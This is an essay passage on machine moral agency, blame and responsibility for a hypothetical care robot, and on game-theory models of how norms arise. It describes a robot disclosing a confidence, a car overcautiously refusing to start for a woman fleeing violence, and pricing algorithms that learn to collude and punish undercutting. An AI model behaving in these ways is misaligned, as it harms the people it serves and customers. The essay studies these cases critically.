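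Misselhorn takes a position between these. A common theory that goes back to Hume holds that a reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", which is an attitude in favour of something being the case. Misselhorn thinks a machine can act for moral reasons in a functional sense if it has internal states that function as beliefs and pro-attitudes. One state in the care robot might represent that the woman understands her refusal, and another might favour respecting such refusals. If an engineer altered the first state, the robot should behave differently. This standard is more demanding than that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a chess computer wants to win if assuming that it does is the best way to predict its moves. It also excludes the thermostat, which has no states that concern anyone's rights or wishes.

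Misselhorn describes functional moral agents as covering only the cognitive side of morality, and so far only in narrow domains. She also denies that they are responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires free will and genuine thoughts. On her account, the robot could keep a secret because of a moral consideration and still owe nobody an explanation if it failed to keep one.

### What blame presupposes

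Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which Gaus draws on, begins with how people react to each other. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would resent him only in the second case. We feel resentment when someone shows us ill will or indifference, indignation when he shows it to others, and guilt when we have shown it ourselves. All three rest on a demand that people treat each other with some degree of goodwill.

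Strawson describes two ways in which resentment can be misplaced. Sometimes the person has an excuse, such as that he was pushed or did not know. We go on expecting goodwill from him, because nothing he did showed a lack of it. In other cases, he is a small child or severely deranged, and we exempt him. The philosopher Paul Russell explains that an exempt person is the wrong target for resentment in general, not just on this occasion. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We might fight or even negotiate with him, but we could only pretend to quarrel with him.

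A nurse who told the daughter might have an excuse, for instance that the daughter had tricked her. If she has none, the woman who blames her is asking her to see that the woman had a claim on her silence, admit that she failed to respect it, and behave differently for that reason. The robot can say all this, and a technician can make sure that it behaves differently. But the repair would work even if the robot had said nothing, and without the repair its words would not guarantee any change. The woman has good reason to take the objective attitude towards the robot by switching it off and complaining to the manufacturer. The robot needs no excuse because it is exempt from blame.

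Exemption comes in degrees, however. Strawson says that parents shift between managing young children and holding them responsible, because children gradually become able to respond to moral demands. A machine might develop this ability gradually too. It would have to apply a criticism to new cases without retraining, object when the criticism was unfair, and hold others to the rule it had broken. None of these requirements is about what the machine is made of, although people who think responsibility requires feeling would add feeling to the list.

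People already blame robots. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported two online experiments in which 316 people judged a human or a robot that had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for failing to make the sacrifice. But being blamed isn't enough to make something responsible. People also get angry at printers, and Strawson's distinction allows that such reactions can be mistaken.

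*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the view that robots cannot be responsible as humans are. It argues that our practices of praise and blame mostly encourage people to follow moral rules, and that some robots could follow such rules. Much everyday blame does work this way. A nursing home that reprimands a nurse for carelessly revealing a patient's secret may only want her to be more careful. But the patient usually wants more, and would feel cheated if the nurse kept every secret from then on but never admitted she had done wrong.

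### Asking a practical question instead

Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far machines should be included in practices where we normally assume that everyone is responsible, instead of asking what moral agency is and whether machines have it. They think people in that debate often mean different things by "moral agency", and that an answer would not tell a hospital what to do.

Behdadi and Munthe draw on a 2010 argument by Linda Johansson. Much like Coeckelbergh, she appealed to appearances, arguing that we should treat a machine that shows the outward signs of a mind as if it had one. Behdadi and Munthe add that it is safer to treat a non-agent as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. But this precaution can also harm people. If the nursing home holds the robot responsible for the broken promise, the company that trained it may escape criticism, and the woman gets an apology from the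 robot, the only party that cannot do anything about the problem.

Behdadi and Munthe's practical question is the right one for a nursing home, which can decide who reviews a robot's decisions without a theory of moral agency. They allow that the robot's capacities can still be reasons to choose one arrangement over another. For example, asking a robot to justify itself is pointless if its explanations have no connection with how it decides.

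They also raise a "demarcation problem": any criterion that excludes robots from these practices might also exclude some people. A man with advanced dementia may be no more able to answer for breaking a confidence than the robot. Part of the worry disappears if we separate what someone can be blamed for from what others owe him. We do not blame this man, but we still owe him care, privacy and respect. A test for blame can therefore apply equally to people and machines without putting anyone's protection at risk.

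### Competence in place of agency

Malle also sets the question of agency aside and asks which abilities a robot would need to be morally competent. He and Scheutz list five elements, which the care robot could have to different degrees.

| Element | What it would involve for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Norms | Rules such as confidentiality, stored with the situations they apply to |
| Moral vocabulary | Correct use of words such as "promise", "fault" and "forgive" |
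| Moral judgement | Recognising that telling the daughter broke a norm, and how serious this was |
| Moral action | Choosing something the norms allow, such as a reminder in an hour |
| Moral communication | Explaining its choice, answering criticism and apologising |

This lets engineers build and test the elements separately. Communication is the element closest to what the woman wants from the nurse. If the robot can explain accurately that it told her daughter because it classed the refusal as confused, she learns what to complain about. But the list does not settle whether she should address the complaint to the robot, which might explain itself well and still be something that people manage and repair.

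In September 2026, Libert and colleagues argued that agents built on language models lack something even more basic, a coherent pattern of decisions. They proposed four conditions:

- Rewording a case should not change the verdict.
- As the stakes rise, the verdicts should not swing back and forth.
- Repeating the same case should mostly give the same verdict.
- The model should choose an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits.

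The study tested nine models in three simulated jobs, each with five wordings and five levels of stakes. In one job, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, at a price that ranged from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as one would hope. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend it as the price rose, but more likely again at the highest price. Performance in one job did not predict performance in another. On a combined scale with a maximum of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when deciding whether to stop a chemical spill, but 0.21 when a bank's customer asked about data policies.

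No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet the kind of thing one can align with anybody's norms. This goes too far, because they did not test people, who also change their verdicts with the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72% chose a health programme described as saving 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. Several of the nine models also now have successors.

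A model can also get a high combined score by being rigid, a risk that Libert and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet scored a respectable 0.81 on the bank's data policies because it nearly always disclosed them. Yet judging by its score on the fourth condition, it chose wrongly in over a quarter of the cases where the right answer was clear. A machine with one fixed rule could do well on the first three conditions without understanding why the rule matters.

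The instability they found bears on accountability. If the robot keeps a secret when the woman says "don't tell my daughter" but not when she says "my daughter shouldn't hear about this", it cannot explain the difference by saying that she understood what she was refusing, since she understood it both times. Libert and colleagues leave open whether such models have a stable policy that the wording obscures or only react to the wording. In the second case, the robot would have no reason to give when asked. A person who contradicts herself can at least notice it when someone shows her both answers, and decide which one she stands by.

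### Norms and agency in animals

Philosophers who study animals have found it useful to separate the debate about whether animals have moral agency from the debate about whether they have social norms, as Fitzpatrick (2026) does in *Animal Normativity*. An animal might follow a norm without being answerable for breaking it, and might act out of concern for another animal where no norm exists.

In 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then set one of the chains to shock another monkey. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one stopped pulling either chain for 12 days. The philosopher Mark Rowlands uses the term "moral subject" for a creature that acts from moral motives but is not responsible for what it does. If the monkey that went hungry was moved by the other's distress, it was a moral subject, but nobody would blame a monkey that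 kept pulling the shock chain.

Norms are harder to establish. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues reported in 2015 that chimpanzees looked much longer at films of chimpanzees killing an infant than at other films, including ones of ordinary aggression. This suggests they found the killing unexpected, but not that they thought it forbidden, since people also stare at things that merely surprise them.

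*Ethical content in artificial intelligence systems* extends the term "moral subject" to machines that people use as instruments. The term fits them badly because it implies a moral motive, and a mere instrument has no motives. A talking care robot, unlike a monkey, can state a norm, apply it and apologise for breaking it, but there is much less reason to think that another's distress moves it. People have to manage the consequences of what either one does.

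### Whether anyone should build moral machines

If a machine cannot answer for its decisions, perhaps nobody should give it moral decisions to make. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that machine ethicists have not justified building robots that reason morally without human input at the time. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can do harm, but we train it to be safe and do not ask it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the Corti system listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who decides what to do and is responsible for the decision.

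Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the other usual reasons for giving robots moral reasoning. Robots can hurt people, but so can lawnmowers, which are made safer with guards rather than moral reasoning. Some robots are too complex to predict, but people can restrict where they use them. AlphaGo's moves surprised its designers but did no harm because it could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to say both that machines need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable and that we should trust them. A robot that refuses immoral requests can also do harm. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills, while research continues.

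Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that the useful question is which machines should make which moral decisions, and where. They think simple, single-purpose moral machines are already possible, such as a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They do not say that anyone should build such a car. They answer the objection that people will never agree on which ethics to program by pointing to broad agreement in some areas, including the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics.

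Adam Poulsen and several other machine ethicists also responded jointly. In their response, Fabio Fossa argues that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task. If a person would need moral judgement to do a job, then anyone who automates that job gives the machine a moral role, whatever they call it. Ben Byford points out that a self-driving car often has no time to consult its passenger. Poulsen adds that a therapy dog that understood its patients' values would be a better therapy dog.

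Both sides are partly right about the care robot. Its designers could follow Corti's example and have it report every refusal to an on-call nurse, who is bound by confidentiality and can explain her decision to the woman the next day. For a serious decision, this is better than anything the robot could do alone. But the robot also has to decide how often and how firmly to remind the woman, and whether to mention the tablets in front of a visitor. It can't refer all of these decisions to a nurse, especially where it is being used because there are too few nurses. Fossa's point applies here, because a robot with no rule about visitors will still either mention the tablets or not.

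The proposed moratorium would now fail to cover its main target. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots that routinely give moral advice, but few advertise ethical reasoning as the product.

### Who answers for the robot

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that it would be unfair to hold manufacturers responsible for what learning machines do, because the manufacturers cannot predict it, and that the machines cannot be responsible either. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that nobody is responsible for a war crime by such a weapon if nobody programmed it to commit one, nobody could have foreseen it, and nobody had control once the operation began.

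Whether someone can be held to account for a harm depends a great deal on what they have to foresee. The care robot's manufacturer could not have known that the robot would tell this woman's daughter on this evening. But it could easily have known that a robot that learns from conversation will sometimes reveal something told to it in confidence, especially now that researchers have measured how much a model's decisions can depend on wording. Similarly, people who buy a puppy can expect it to chew shoes, even if they can't predict which ones.

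Susan and Michael Anderson, in their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, want the people who design and build a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* extends this to those who delegate decisions to machines. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues considered the harder case of a program that rewrites itself and held that its designer is still responsible.

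Which of these people is at fault depends on what went wrong. If engineers rewarded the robot for every report a family received, they made it more likely to disclose secrets. If the nursing home promised residents, without checking, that the robot was discreet, the home misled them. If the daughter got the secret from the robot by pretending to be a doctor, most of the blame is hers. Several people can share the blame without any of it being assigned to the robot.

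Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about autonomous weapons, suggested that someone should agree to take responsibility before anyone uses the machine. Behdadi and Munthe object that if blame depends on what people deserve, I cannot remove it from a wrongdoer by declaring myself responsible for what he did. This objection is serious if the robot is itself a wrongdoer. If the robot is exempt from blame, however, there is no blame to remove, and the volunteer is only promising to supervise it and deal with the results. That promise must still be reasonable. It would be unreasonable to have a night nurse press a button to accept responsibility for forty robots without being able to watch them or change their settings, because the nurse's main role would then be to take the blame.

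Sometimes a robot will break a promise even though everybody took reasonable care. Then there may be nobody to blame, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van. But people can owe something without being at fault. In many US states, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A company that profits from care robots could accept a similar duty to compensate people whose secrets the robots reveal.

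Money would not give the woman everything she could have demanded of the nurse. She also wants someone to explain what happened, acknowledge that she had a right to expect silence, and make sure it does not happen again. A manager at the nursing home can do all of this if the manufacturer gives him access to the robot's records and the power to change its rules. The home can tell residents his name before it switches the robot on.

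## How norms arise and last in a population

The manager of a nursing home can set rules for its robots, but he cannot create a social norm just by announcing one. A norm is in force only when enough people follow a rule and react to those who break it. In the community where sons decide about their mothers' treatment, the custom could outlast everyone alive today, because their children will have learned what others expect. Researchers often use evolutionary game theory to study how a rule takes hold in a population and why it lasts when individuals could often do better by breaking it. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat this approach as the collective side of machine ethics, alongside programs that reason about single cases.

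### Why cooperation tends to collapse

The usual starting point is again the prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest form, a person who cooperates gives up *c* so that the other person gains a larger amount, *b*. Refusing to cooperate is called defecting. The table shows what you earn.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| You defect | *b* | 0 |

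In the guilt model, a favour took 1 point from the giver (*c*) and gave 2 points to the receiver (*b*). If two agency carers share one shift and will never meet again, each is 1 point better off refusing such a favour, whatever the other does.

In evolutionary game theory, nobody has to work this out, because agents tend to copy those who earn more. In the models below, an agent A who earns *f_A* compares herself with a randomly chosen agent B who earns *f_B*, and copies B's strategy with this probability:

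*P(A copies B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))*

The formula has the same form as the one for reward models, with earnings in place of scores. *β* measures how much earnings matter. If it is zero, A copies B half the time, whoever earns more. If B earns 1 point more than A, A copies B with probability 52.5% when *β* is 0.1 and 73% when *β* is 1.

Imitation can destroy cooperation even when agents only slightly favor copying those who earn more. Suppose everyone in a population of 100 meets everyone else, cooperating costs an agent *c* = 1 and gives the other agent *b* = 2, and earnings affect imitation with strength *β* = 0.1. A single defector among cooperators then has about a 10% chance of eventually converting everyone, compared with 1% if earnings made no difference. A single cooperator among defectors has a chance of about four in a million. Researchers have found that kinship, repeated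 meetings and reputation, among other things, can reverse these odds. People can also sustain cooperation by making agreements.

### Agreements made in advance

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, let agents make a deal before they play a single prisoner's dilemma. A *proposer* asks her partner to commit to cooperating, and gives up an amount *ε* to arrange this, such as the time it takes to write an agreement down. If the partner accepts and then defects, he has to compensate the proposer by paying her *δ*. If he refuses the deal, they don't play, and both get nothing. The population also contains four other types:

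- *Cooperators* always cooperate and accept any deal.
- *Defectors* never cooperate and refuse every deal.
- *Fake committers* accept a deal and then defect anyway.
- *Free-riders* cooperate if someone else arranges a deal, but otherwise defect.

The table shows what the type in each row earns from the type in each column when *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *ε* = 0.25 and *δ* = 4, which is one of the cases in the paper.

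| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fake committer who meets a proposer gains 2 points from the favour and loses 4 in compensation (*b* − *δ* = −2). The proposer loses 1 point by doing the favour and 0.25 by arranging the deal, but receives the fake committer's 4 points (*δ* − *c* − *ε* = 2.75). When two proposers meet, only one of them has to arrange the deal, so on average each earns *b* − *c* − *ε*/2, or 0.875.

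To see which type has the advantage, imagine a population divided equally between proposers and free-riders. A free-rider does better than the proposer whenever the two meet, because she gets the benefit of the deal without arranging it. But free-riders get nothing from each other, whereas proposers cooperate among themselves. Proposers therefore average about 0.81 points and free-riders only 0.5. The same comparison with defectors and fake committers gives two conditions for proposers to have the advantage over all three:

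*ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4*

Here, arranging a deal has to take less than 0.67 points and the compensation has to be more than 1.19. If arranging one took 0.8 points, proposers would average 0.4 against free-riders, who would still average 0.5 and tend to take over.

Even when both conditions hold, cooperators can replace proposers. In a population of proposers, cooperators do slightly better because they never arrange anything. Defectors of all kinds can then exploit the cooperators, and proposers can later replace the defectors. Han and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 would go through such cycles but would spend most of its time with everyone proposing.

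In their later survey, Han and Pereira report that raising the compensation beyond roughly the arrangement cost plus the benefit of cooperation, which is 2.25 points in this example, makes no further difference. At that level, a proposer whose partner cheats ends up with 1 point, the same as if he had cooperated and the deal had been free to arrange. Han and Pereira conclude that contracts about small matters do not need extreme penalties, which might put people off signing. This advice is sensible, but the warning about putting people off goes beyond the 2013 model, in which nobody breaks a deal by accident and so honest partners have no reason to fear a large penalty.

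A larger penalty can also make up for poor enforcement. If proposers receive compensation only some of the time, their advantage depends on the average amount they receive. With a penalty of 4 points, they would keep their advantage as long as they collected it from at least three cheats in ten.

The more serious weakness is free-riding on the work of arranging deals. Proposers can reduce it by insisting that partners share this work, and they then have the advantage as long as arranging a deal takes less than 2(*b* − *c*), or 2 points here, which is three times the earlier limit. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) also lets players leave the game, and considers incentives for people who commit not to defect and then either cooperate or leave.

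### Agreements in larger groups

Many norms protect something a whole group shares, such as a clean staff kitchen. The standard model is the public goods game. Suppose five carers can each put 1 point into a pot, and the contents are tripled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each carer gains 2 points. If one contributes nothing, she gains 2.4 points and the others gain 1.4 each.

Carers could agree in advance to contribute, but some may refuse to commit. The others can then abandon the project, which also deprives those willing to contribute, or go ahead and limit what those who refused get, for instance by locking the kitchen. Han and Pereira report that restricting access leads to more contributions than abandoning the project, especially in large groups, even if the restrictions are quite expensive. They also found that it helps if an institution arranges the agreements, because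 then nobody can leave this work to her colleagues. This is one reason for a nursing home to have a written policy on confidentiality, instead of expecting every patient to negotiate with every nurse.

### Judging people's intentions

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes commitment as the reverse of recognising intentions, since a person who commits herself shows others what she intends. If they can already tell what she intends, they may not need the commitment. Close friends, for example, rarely ask each other for a contract, and someone who did might cause offence.

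Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, added agents who first predict what their partner will do, with a confidence between 0 and 1. If an agent's confidence is above her threshold, she acts on the prediction, cooperating with a partner who seems likely to cooperate and defecting against one who doesn't. Otherwise she proposes a commitment. For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 would act on a prediction she held with a confidence of 0.9, but would propose a commitment if her confidence were 0.4. She may also be overconfident. The model includes a ratio of accuracy to confidence, and if this is 0.8, predictions held with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 72% of the time.

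An intermediate threshold for trusting predictions about others' intentions worked best. Agents who trusted their predictions too easily were exploited by defectors, and agents who were too cautious arranged agreements they didn't need. Judging intentions increased cooperation most when agreements were expensive to arrange or hard to enforce, because agents who proposed agreements without judging intentions did badly in those conditions. It helped less when predictions were poor, and free-riders took over when accuracy was too low.

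The result fits the familiar pattern of people relying on trust within a family and on contracts with strangers. But the model treats an intention as a prediction of the partner's next move, whereas people also care about why someone acts. A carer who helps only because the manager is watching and one who helps out of kindness would look the same to these agents.

### Punishment without an agreement

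People also punish those who have agreed to nothing. In models of *costly punishment*, an agent gives up something to reduce a defector's earnings, as a neighbour might spoil her own afternoon by confronting someone who has behaved badly. Han and colleagues compared costly punishment with the agreements they modelled in 2013. When arranging an agreement took 0.05 points, punishers who gave up the same amount had to take about 14 points from each defector, seven times the value of a favour, to produce as much cooperation.

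Punishment worked better than agreements when both greatly reduced the payoffs of those who used them, because it also affects free-riders, who can avoid owing compensation by not making agreements. But an agreement exposes people only to penalties they have accepted, whereas punishment can fall on the wrong people. In some experiments, players have punished others for being generous, and a model that allows this *antisocial punishment* may have much less cooperation.

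This makes penalties under an agreement easier to justify, because each person could have rejected the rule. However, anyone in the model who turns down a deal loses only what she might have gained from it. Outside the model, a mother who depends on her son to pay her rent could lose her home by turning down a deal with him.

Punishment also needs explaining because, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, people who punish defectors provide a public good, so those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can do better than the punishers. One solution is for group members to punish cheaters together, as in a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles described in Scientific American. For example, if ten colleagues each refuse to swap shifts with someone who never returns the favour, none of them gives up much.

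Agreements can also help punishment become established. Han and Pereira describe a population in which some agents propose deals, some punish defectors and some punish cooperators. The proposers limit the spread of agents who punish cooperators, which gives those who punish defectors a chance to spread. The punishers of defectors can then replace the proposers, because they cooperate with each other without needing a deal. Cooperation was higher in this population than in those without agreements or without punishment.

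### Apologies that are expensive enough

People sometimes break agreements by mistake. If two people each have a 10% chance of failing to do their part each day, they have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through ten days without a lapse. An agreement that ended with the first lapse would rarely last.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied agreements that cover many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Without apologies, the most successful agents cooperated for as long as the agreement lasted, then took revenge by defecting in every later round. This strategy did better than walking away, and usually better than tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The threat of revenge increased cooperation, but revenge also ended many relationships in which nobody had meant any harm.

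The researchers then let an agent who defected apologise by paying her partner an amount *γ*, after which the agreement continued. Suppose again that *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. A fake committer who defects in every round and always apologises earns *b* − *γ* per round from an honest partner, while an honest agent in her place would earn *b* − *c*. If an apology takes only 0.5 points, the fake earns 1.5 per round and the honest agent 1, so cheating pays. If it takes 1.5 points, the fake earns only 0.5. An apology therefore has to be more expensive than cooperating would have been, and forgiveness worked best when it was also less expensive than the compensation for ending the agreement:

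*c < γ < δ*

When apologies required too little sacrifice (*γ* below *c*), fake apologizers took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge had produced without apologies. The guilt model discussed earlier has the same lower limit.

When agents could choose both how much to pay for their own mistakes and how much to demand for others' mistakes, those who demanded more than they would pay always did badly. This resembles Strawson's idea of justice, that people who insist on their own claims must acknowledge the same claims by others, though the agents arrived at it without any concept of justice.

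The model also suggests that a robot's effortless apology creates no incentive to prevent the next lapse. If the manufacturer had to pay the patient whenever its robot revealed a secret, the company would have that incentive, so the payment would have some of the effect that an apology has in the model.

### A definition that does not depend on human psychology

In these models, people can agree that cooperation has spread without agreeing that a norm exists. The agents have no beliefs about what others think they ought to do, so they cannot meet Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition based only on behaviour, so that it can apply to animals and machines as well as people. It has three parts:

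1. There is a regularity in how members of a community behave.
2. The members maintain it socially. They can affect each other, they act as if they have something at stake, and they can reward or punish each other by affecting it.
3. It is one of several possible outcomes, so that similar communities in similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

The second condition excludes behaviour that the environment explains. If all the animals in a dry region drink at the only pool, they are not following a norm. The third condition excludes cases in which agents influence each other but always end up in the same place. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*.

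Sharecropping, in which a farm labourer gives part of the crop to the landowner, shows how the environment and a norm can together shape a practice. It spreads the risk of a bad harvest, which helps to explain why it is common. But the risk does not determine how the crop is divided. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone in a village used the same terms, yet the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

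Each part of the definition has a test:

1. Measure whether behaviour becomes more alike across the population.
2. Remove the members' ability to affect what others have at stake, and see whether the regularity disappears. A regularity that persists can still count if the same community maintained it socially in the past, since people may go on following a rule they have internalised.
3. Run the system many times from similar starting conditions, and see whether it settles on different outcomes.

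Trading firms' race for speed fails the third test. When a price changes in one market, the first firm to react in another makes the profit. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The race passes the first two tests because all the firms behave alike and each invests because its rivals do. But it always leads towards the highest speed that technology allows. If all the firms held back, the first to invest would take the profits, and the others could not punish it. Eric Budish and colleagues, whose 2015 study Anagnou and Salge use, argue that the race would end if markets processed orders in frequent batches instead of one at a time.

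Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and used temporary price wars to punish any that undercut the others. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices. Anagnou and Salge contrast these algorithms with the trading firms because the algorithms can sanction each other and reach many outcomes. A full version of the second test would prevent the algorithms from reacting to each other's prices and check whether prices fell.

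The 2013 model of agreements is a less obvious case. Cooperation in the model depends on compensation, so it passes the second test. But Han and colleagues found that the population spent most of its time proposing deals, whatever mixture of types it began with. By the third test, the agreements are social scaffolding, because the payoffs determine the outcome. A model in which groups could agree on different things might produce norms.

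Strawson expected almost every moral system to include some duty not to injure others. If all communities came to forbid unprovoked violence because none could survive otherwise, the third condition would prevent that rule from counting as a norm, even though it is as good an example of social morality as any. Anagnou and Salge could reply that communities still differ about what counts as provocation and whom the rule protects, just as villages differ over shares of the crop. The detailed rules would then count as norms, but the general ban on unprovoked violence that they share still would not.

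The definition is most useful for finding norms that a search for human psychology would miss, and less useful for deciding whether a machine takes part in social morality. A pricing algorithm can punish its rival for cutting prices, but it can't accuse the rival of doing wrong, and the rival can't object that the punishment was unfair.

### What imitation leaves out

Agents in most of these models choose from a list of strategies that researchers wrote in advance. Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge this, and add that an agent can replace its strategy with a more profitable one but cannot combine features of two strategies into a new one. The agent also cannot consider whether a strategy is right. The nurse who keeps a mother's secret has thought about what the custom does to mothers, and she may persuade a colleague who gains nothing by agreeing with her. In a model of imitation, her colleagues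 would copy her only if she seemed to be doing well, so they would be unlikely to copy her while they are blaming her.

Cooperation is also only part of morality. Pereira and Saptawijaya distinguish three aspects: evaluating interests (utilitarianism), balancing them fairly (mutualism) and fulfilling obligations (theories of virtue). These games mostly deal with balancing interests, and only among agents who can help each other. A man with advanced dementia may never be able to return a favour. Agents who helped him would score lower in these games than those who didn't, so helping him would die out unless something else supported it.

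Researchers also disagree about what made people moral. The mutualist Nicolas Baumard thinks morality began with the need for partners. As people came to depend more on working together, those who treated others fairly attracted partners more easily. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gives punishment a larger role. In his account, bands of armed hunters punished members who broke the rules, and a conscience evolved because people who could restrain themselves did better. The two explanations are partly compatible, since losing partners is also a kind of punishment.

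Pereira and Saptawijaya report a further criticism from Boehm, that mathematical models concentrate on cheats and neglect bullies, who take what they want. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, a defector can withhold a favour, but he cannot take anything by force or make others follow a rule that suits him. The custom about sons comes more from that sort of power than from cheating, so a model of favours will not explain much of it.

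### Punishment can support almost any norm

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects. Which behaviour a group enforces can depend on accidents of its history. In their model, people may also punish those who fail to punish, which sustains enforcement.

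Suppose twenty nurses work on a ward in the community of sons. A nurse who tells a son about his mother's refusal loses 1 point, because upsetting the mother bothers her. If she keeps quiet, each of her nineteen colleagues treats her coldly, and she loses 0.1 points for each of them, or 1.9 in total. So she tells the son. Now suppose that on another ward, a nurse who keeps a secret from a son loses 1 point because he makes her life difficult, but one who talks loses 1.9 because her colleagues blame her. She keeps the secret. Both norms are stable for the same reason, which doesn't depend on whether they are good for patients.

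The pricing algorithms are a real example among machines. Their punishments keep prices high, which benefits sellers and harms customers, who cannot punish. Engineers who let norms emerge among machines may therefore get an effective norm that serves only the machines' owners.

Competition between groups might remove some harmful norms. Boyd and Richerson have argued that lasting differences between groups allow selection between them, since groups with more useful customs may grow or attract imitators. But a custom that helps a group compete can still be unjust to some of its members. For example, a village that makes its daughters work without pay may grow richer than its neighbours, who may then copy the custom.

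The ward's custom could also change from within. If ten of the nineteen colleagues stopped blaming nurses who kept secrets, the remaining blame would total 0.9 points, less than the distress of telling. Nurses would then start keeping secrets, including some who had never objected to the custom. A good rule of confidentiality could collapse the same way on the other ward if ten nurses there decided that gossip was harmless.

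## Linking the ethics of single machines to the morality of groups

Pereira and Saptawijaya divide machine ethics into two realms. In the individual realm, researchers model the knowledge and reasoning of one agent. A program like MedEthEx, for example, can weigh a patient's refusal, but no other agent reacts to its decision. In the collective realm, researchers use evolutionary models to study how norms emerge in populations of agents that constantly react to each other but hardly reason. Most of these agents only follow strategies from a list. People both reason about right and wrong and live under each other's rules.

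### Reasoning agents in evolving populations

Pereira and Saptawijaya want to link the ethics of single machines to the morality of groups by putting reasoning agents into evolving populations. As a first step, the models of commitment, apology and intention recognition each gave some agents a single mental ability, and cooperation increased. The next step would be to give agents the logic programs that Pereira and Saptawijaya use for single cases. An agent could then rule out forbidden actions, consider what would have happened otherwise, argue for its choice, and adjust its strategy to its neighbours. They hope that engineers could use such models to understand, and eventually build, groups of ethical robots.

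For this link to work, findings about small groups of reasoning agents would have to hold for evolving populations, and vice versa. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite early work that identified a broad class of situations where this is true for certain ways of learning. They say the general question is still open, yet they answer it with a "resounding 'Yes'" for human morality, because human morality involves both thought and evolution. But the fact that it involves both doesn't show which findings about one apply to the other. Their chapter reports no experiment in which the programs that judge the Loop case play the games.

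Language models offer another way to link the two, since the same agent can discuss a norm and play a game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) put eight such agents into a version of Boyd and Richerson's punishment model. The agents ate out in two groups and split the bill, which gave each an incentive to order the expensive meal. Each agent's prompt gave it one of four strategies, such as always ordering the cheap meal and scolding anyone who didn't. After a meal, an agent could adopt the strategy of a more successful one. Punishment again supported cooperation. But the strategies came from the prompts and a formula determined who copied whom, so the agents never had to consider whether the norm was good.

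### Starting from the whole system

In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) argue that research on machines' moral decisions concentrates too much on dilemmas for a single agent, and is generally unproductive because moral decisions depend so heavily on context. They instead look at ethics from the standpoint of a sociotechnical system, which includes people, organisations, the technology that acts for them and the norms that hold between them. These norms give each agent a practical basis for its decisions.

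In the care robot's case, a designer would first settle who owes what to whom. The nursing home may owe the woman confidentiality, and her doctor may have the authority to lift that rule if she is in danger. If her daughter then hears about the tablets, the outcome alone does not show whether the robot did wrong. That depends on whether the doctor lifted the rule, and someone has to be able to ask. Chopra and Singh make accountability central partly because they think we need it to assess outcomes that look ethical or unethical at first sight.

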